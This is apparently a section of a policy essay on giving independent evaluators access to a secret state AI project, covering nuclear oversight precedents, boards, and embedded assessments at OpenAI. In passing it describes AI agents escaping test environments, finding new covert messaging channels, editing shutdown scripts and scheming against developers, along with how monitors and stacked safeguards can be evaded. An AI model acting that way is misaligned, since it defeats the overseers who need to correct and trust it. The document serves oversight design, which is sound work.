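The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a stronger legal position because it is independent of the Energy Department, whose nuclear weapons plants it reviews. Congress established the board in 1988. A year earlier, a House investigation had found serious safety problems at those plants, which were struggling to meet the Pentagon's demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*.

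The Atomic Energy Act requires the Department of Energy to cooperate with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and give it ready access to facilities, staff and information. The Board's staff can monitor secret work directly, including the handling of nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. The Board can't order the department to fix a problem. Its main power is to send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must reply in public, according to Defense Daily.

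In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1 without consulting the Board. The order narrowed this access, partly by exempting less hazardous facilities and any activity that couldn't harm "public health and safety". According to Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018), the department now counted only people beyond a site's boundary as the public. The previous rules had covered workers on the site.

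The Department of Energy's order allowed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to see how the department had decided that a facility was less hazardous. But under the broader exemption, the department would judge whether an activity was dangerous before the Board could check that judgment. The Board objected that the law left decisions about its oversight of the department to the Board. Its staff calculated that the order could limit this oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities.

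A Board member said in April 2019 that the department's staff had twice kept the Board's employees out of meetings at one site. *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019) quotes her calling this a "140 roadblock".

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that parts of the order were inconsistent with long-standing practice and with the law in force when the department issued it. The department had already replaced the order in June 2020, but Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reports that the new version didn't remove all the concerns about access.

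The Board did better than Christle because it could object in public, ask Congress for help and cite a law that entitled it to the information. But the 2018 order still stayed in force for about two years. A secret AI project could train and deploy several models in that time, and its reviewers couldn't hold public meetings about being denied access.

### Aircraft, warheads and AI models

Christle found the A-12's overrun quickly because the companies reported their costs in a standard form and he had the records of earlier aircraft. But if an AI model breaks out of its test environment in 2% of runs, the evaluator has no long record of earlier models to show what that test result has meant in use, and the director has no agreed limit to apply.

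In 1990, however, the standards for warheads set no numerical limit on the risk of scattering plutonium. Drell's panel also warned that nobody could physically confirm a risk as low as one in a million for every possible accident. Its members had to use judgment, as AI evaluators do, but they had better measurements to base it on.

AI safeguards also differ from Sandia's switches because an AI agent can look for a way around them. Suppose two safeguards each stop 999 out of 1,000 escape attempts in separate tests. A developer can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both would fail, because an agent that gets past the first may use what it learned to get past the second. OpenAI's agents likewise found a new way to exchange messages within days of losing the old one.

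Time is another difference. The Drell panel took about six months, which was reasonable for weapons that stay in service for decades, but an AI model's builders might replace it before a similar panel could report. Christle's example is more encouraging, because he needed only a day or two once he had the data. But he already knew the method, and the A-12's figures were already available in a familiar format.

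Like the known AI incidents, these weapons cases can't show how often self-assessment fails. Their evidence about reporting lines probably applies to AI better than the other evidence in this section, because it doesn't depend on the technology.

The panel also wanted Los Alamos and Livermore, the two US laboratories that designed nuclear warheads, to lead the red teams for each other's designs. Each had the necessary clearances and expertise but had not built the weapon it would be examining. This remedy would be harder to copy for a state that put all its best AI researchers into one secret project, because it would have no second laboratory to ask.

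## Giving a second team access without ending the secrecy

A state with only one secret AI project can still form a second team inside the project or clear outsiders to join it. Either choice adds people to the access list, which need-to-know rules allow if the state makes checking the model an official task.

The table lists four possible arrangements by how many people each would add to an access list of about 30. The sizes are illustrative guesses, except the last, which comes from a proposal by Kokotajlo.

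| Check | People added | Access to the model | Who appoints and pays them | What they can stop | Conflict that remains |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | 5–10 | White-box, if its charter says so | An official above the project's director | Whatever its charter allows | Its members' careers depend on the project |
| Cleared board | About 10 | Usually reports only | The president or Congress | Any step that needs its vote | It may want the project to win, and it relies on other people's evidence |
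| Embedded outside evaluators | 10–30 | Anything from queries to white-box, by agreement | Their own employers, with the project's consent | Usually nothing | They want to be invited back |
| Wide access for researchers | 10,000 | Queries only | Universities and other employers | Nothing directly | Few ties to the project, but little depth |

### A separate team inside the project

An internal team is the easiest of these options to keep secret. Its review would be another self-assessment, though, unless its head reported to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the delivery date. The team would also need its own copy of the weights and its own computers, because OpenAI's Superalignment team showed that access is of little use when someone else limits the computing power.

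Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two such teams for a US government project. An internal audit team would examine how well the project manages its risks, going beyond the usual government oversight. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development, and would not include the people who manage those risks. For example, an engineer who has spent three months building a filter against attack code shouldn't also estimate how often attack code gets through.

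The technical teams would have to report to both groups and the project's leaders at regular intervals, when a model shows a capability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework set this factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these factors would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

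She also wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders hear about a danger before they have to act on it. But the technical teams would still write these reports. If a project copied only the reporting rules, its auditors would receive more reports without any way to check them, so the charter should state that auditors can run their own tests on the system's internals.

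A second internal team would probably be biased too, but its bias could be different. In the company-valuation experiments by Moore and colleagues, the two sides' advisers erred in opposite directions, and the midpoint between them was $13.7 million the first time and $13.9 million the second, very close to the professors' valuation of $14 million. Opposite biases may not cancel so closely in other cases, and a director can't average "safe" and "unsafe". But if the teams disagreed, she would at least know, and could ask what evidence would settle the disagreement.

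Giving a second team access works only if its members feel that they are on the opposite side from the builders. If they came from the builders' team and expect to return to it, they are in much the same position as military officers who review their own service's weapons.

### A board with a binding vote

An internal team can find a problem and still lose the argument. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore give the decision to a civilian-led board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to approve or reject the project's main steps. The technical teams would have to come to the board at four kinds of checkpoint:

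- before the main training run begins
- after that run, before further training shapes the model's behaviour
- before anyone in the project uses the model for real work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Before each step, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. This formalizes the economists' rule of assuming the worst. Builders who left out a shutdown test would weaken their own case, if the board knew to expect one.

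Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set numerical limits on risk, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it requires reactor designs to keep large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. She admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, but she would still hold the project to that standard, so she concludes that it would probably have to pause. A single national project could pause without a domestic competitor overtaking it, though its leaders would still worry about foreign ones.

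Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, but passing a checkpoint would need a supermajority. Suppose the board has nine members, and each has an even chance of voting for a dangerous model. With a simple majority, the board approves it half the time. If approval requires six votes, the chance falls to 25%. The stricter rule also blocks more safe models. If each member has an 80% chance of approving a safe model, the board rejects it 2% of the time with a simple majority and 9% of the time when six votes are required.

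Those figures assume that the members judge independently. If all nine read the same misleading summary, they may all make the same mistake, in which case it doesn't matter whether the rule requires five votes or nine. The board can't inspect the model itself, so it needs evidence that didn't come through the builders. The internal team is an obvious source because it has access to the model, though it may lack the board's power to stop the model. The project could have the internal team report to the board and let the board decide the team's budget and who leads it.

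Appointments are harder to get right. If the president chooses the members and can dismiss them, a president who wants the system quickly can replace a board that rejects it. Most of the experts who can judge a safety case will also have worked for AI companies, much as Drell's panel included a former director of a weapons laboratory.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

The closest trial of placing outside evaluators inside a secretive developer began at OpenAI in late 2026. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as saying "employee-like access".

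OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | OpenAI can withhold information on several grounds and chooses the interviewees |
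| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal, and a second assessment was still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, past transcripts and safety case documents | No publication of results on internal-only models |
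| Goodfire | What models' internals show during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.)

These agreements give outside testers deeper access than most earlier tests did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo and METR can now look at checkpoints and records from training. METR can also set its own priorities within its one training run and change its experiments as it learns more.

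Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors whose stated job is to analyse the models' internals. OpenAI's descriptions of the other three, as thezvi quotes them, list models, checkpoints, data, monitoring records and tools for independent testing, but don't mention activations or weights. Goodfire also has the closest commercial tie to OpenAI. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. So the most detailed analysis of the models may come from the group least suited to contradict OpenAI in public, though Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings.

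Apollo Research largely got the questions it wanted. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to support: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the models never attempted it while staff were using them, and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt. The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitoring catches only half of all attempts, a model that has made three still has a one-in-eight chance of having gone undetected.

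Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adopts nearly the same four points for Apollo's work at OpenAI. But Apollo accepted "scoped rules of access" instead of the employee-level access it had called for.

### How far from an employee's access

The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and limited contact with its staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx said interviews matter because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

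A list of approved interviewees could easily hide something without anyone intending it. Suppose two of a project's 30 people know about a deleted test run, and managers approve ten people for interviews. Even if the managers pick names at random, there is a 44% chance (20/30 × 19/29) that neither of the two is on the list, and managers who know about the run could deliberately leave both off.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically impractical. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). That promise is useful, but Apollo would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had kept it, because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property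 and unfavourable, such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at a developer. Its experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the November agreement was "less expansive". thezvi notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack were failures to follow such commitments.

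OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The reply is a fair description of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised something else in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's post linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks only for independent assessments of safety controls. The post left out Altman's pledge, as thezvi points out.

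### Money, redaction and the right to complain

Transluce's terms are the easiest to examine because it published them in some detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The six-week pilot starts in early December, so it includes Christmas and New Year.

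Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its own report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

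In a state project, where every model is internal-only, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would prevent an evaluator from publishing any results. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access to that committee. A secret project could use almost the same arrangement, replacing the committee with a board whose members have security clearances.

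METR has tried a related arrangement with several developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which secrets it could include. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to product releases. That schedule would suit a project that never releases anything.

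The OpenAI pilot was in dispute within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI wasn't providing the promised access and had interpreted the whole scope as "part of the training of a model". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, including its transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) gives both accounts and reports that neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, which makes it hard to say who is right.

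A memo from Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. An honest report of that kind would still be useful to a decision-maker who had otherwise seen only the builders' claim that the system was safe. It would be less useful if she could ignore it, and the assessors' announced tasks don't include approving or delaying a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

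Meinke could put pressure on OpenAI by complaining where its customers, critics and regulators would see it. Apollo had also secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. An evaluator in a secret project would have to complain to a board or a congressional committee instead. The agreement that grants the evaluator access should therefore also name the people who will receive complaints and require them to answer by a fixed date.

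### Ten thousand outside researchers

Kokotajlo's post for the AI Futures Project suggests that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish their best internal test scores once their models passed agreed benchmarks, and keep an up-to-date safety case open to public comment. Their employees could criticise the safety case online without asking for permission.

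He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety case and the search for misalignment. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from a much wider range of people first. He also thinks the group would find it harder to use the system to seize power, because the rest of society would know what was happening.

The researchers would have only black-box access, querying the system through an API. They would miss the kind of test awareness that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview's activations, which the model did not put in writing. But a larger group is more likely to encounter rare failures. If a fault appears once in a million prompts, ten evaluators who each try 1,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering it. Ten thousand researchers who each try 1,000 prompts would almost certainly trigger it, though somebody would still have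 to recognise it among ten million answers.

Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this drawback, especially project leaders and officials. He expects China's spies to learn most of it anyway, and he doubts that the arguments in a safety case would help a rival build a system faster. That seems right for an argument such as "we tested the final checkpoint 300 times". His doubt is less justified for a safety case that describes how the project guards its weights or which attacks its monitors miss, and a project would have to withhold those parts.

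A state that wants to hide the project's existence can't adopt this plan, and Kokotajlo's aim is to stop anyone from training AGI in secret. A more limited version could open the query interface to several hundred cleared scientists who already work on other classified programmes. They would try many more inputs than an internal team could, but they couldn't ask the wider research community for help, and the state could revoke their access as easily as it had granted it.

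### Testing the weights without taking them away

The main security objection to white-box access is that an evaluator might copy the model. Casper and colleagues proposed "de facto white-box" access, which avoids this by leaving the weights with the developer. There are two main ways to arrange it.

The older approach is a guarded room. The project puts a copy of the model on computers with no outside network connection. Evaluators leave their phones at the door, work on the project's machines and have their notes checked on the way out. They can explore freely, reading activations in the morning and designing a new experiment in the afternoon. Someone other than the builders should check the notes, so that they don't go missing as some did in the A-12 review.

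The newer method is confidential computing, which uses special processors to keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. It can protect the two sides from each other. The project doesn't want the evaluator to take the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the builders to see her tests, because they could then train the model to pass them. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The project and the evaluator agree on the program that will run, including what it may output.
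2. The chip loads the program, computes its cryptographic fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature. If it is valid, the project releases the key that unlocks the weights, and the evaluator releases the key that unlocks her tests.
4. The program runs the tests in protected memory, where the people who operate the machine can't read either side's data.
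5. Only the agreed results come out, along with a fingerprint of the weights, which anyone on the access list can compare with the deployed model.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether suppressing test awareness changes how often the model edits a shutdown script. Her program could steer the model away from test awareness and report that the rate rose from 2% to 9%. She gets the result of a white-box experiment without receiving any activations. She can also build a dozen probes from different wordings to guard against the problem Noël found.

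An evaluator who gets a strange result may want to look at raw activations or read transcripts, but a program that can output anything can also output secrets. Limiting how much data can leave the machine protects the model's weights better than it protects ideas. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and copying it at ten megabytes a day would take about 550 years. But a description of a new training method might fit on one page, and the project would have to trust the evaluator with that, as it trusts the builders.

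Confidential computing also shifts some of the trust to the chipmaker and anyone with physical access to the chips. Researchers have broken such protections using physical access, so builders who run the data centre could in principle attack the machine used to check them. The project's security staff should control that machine. Because a frontier model runs across many chips, the protection also has to cover the connections between them.

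Neither method lets an evaluator learn what happened before she arrived. She can show that the model writes attack code, but the weights don't record that an engineer excluded 12 runs in March, why he excluded them, or which test the team dropped from the plan. At OpenAI, an evaluator could have heard in June about the agents' message board by talking to the right engineer over lunch. To get the same information in a secret project, she needs the right to interview anyone on the access list without a manager in the room, and a log of test runs that the builders can't edit.

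### What a second team costs

The cost that officials will raise first is leaks. Suppose each person on the list has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is:

P(leak) = 1 − 0.999^n

With 30 people, the chance of a leak is 3.0%. Adding a second team of ten raises it to 3.9%, and adding a board of ten raises it to 4.9%. With 10,000 more people, a leak is practically certain. The real leak rate is unknown, and a leak by someone who has seen the internals would do more damage than one by someone who has only asked the model questions. But the comparison suggests that secrecy is a weak reason to refuse access to ten more people, though it is a strong reason to be careful about what 10,000 can see.

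In return, the project gets a second measurement. In the earlier example, the builders explained away half of their alarms and called 8,700 models "safe", of which 1,100 were hazardous. Suppose a second team retests those models with a different method that misses 10% of hazards and falsely flags 10% of harmless models. It would catch 990 of the hazardous models, and a model approved by both teams would have a 1.6% chance of being hazardous, compared with 12.6% for one approved by the builders alone. If the second team's method tended to miss the same kinds of hazards as the builders' and caught only half of the hazardous models, the chance would fall only to 7.4%. The second team should therefore design its own tests.

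It would also delay 760 harmless models. The length of these delays depends mostly on when the evaluators start. A four-week review that begins when training ends adds four weeks, but evaluators who have followed the model through training may need only a few days to repeat the main tests on the final checkpoint. A project that admits evaluators late to save time will therefore probably lose more time or cut the review short.

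Expertise may be harder to find than trust. The same few organisations carry out many of the outside investigations of AI companies. METR, Apollo and Redwood had all worked with OpenAI before the November agreements, and Apollo's whole embedded team has six people. A secret project would need reviewers who understand frontier models, can get a clearance and didn't build the system. Hiring ten people from these groups would leave fewer to check commercial models, while moving ten of the project's own builders to the second team would mean they were reviewing work they had helped to design.

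The last drawback is that the second team can become less independent over time. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", but they can lose that value as they come to depend on the developer's goodwill. METR's investigators acknowledged this pressure. A cleared evaluator would depend on the project even more, since she couldn't publish her work, show it to another employer or find a second project to review.

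Congress could fund the second team separately and fix its size and right of access in law, though the cuts to the Pentagon's test office and the dispute over the nuclear facilities board show that a later administration may weaken these protections. The project could also assign evaluators at random and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests, as in the Gujarat experiment. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually require reviewers to wait before taking a job with the organisation they reviewed.

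Rotating the evaluators would also help, but it would expose the secret to more people. If a ten-person team serves two-year terms, 30 people will have seen the model's internals after six years, and 20 of them will have left. Keeping a few permanent members and rotating the rest would require fewer clearances, but the most experienced evaluators would then have the longest ties to the builders.
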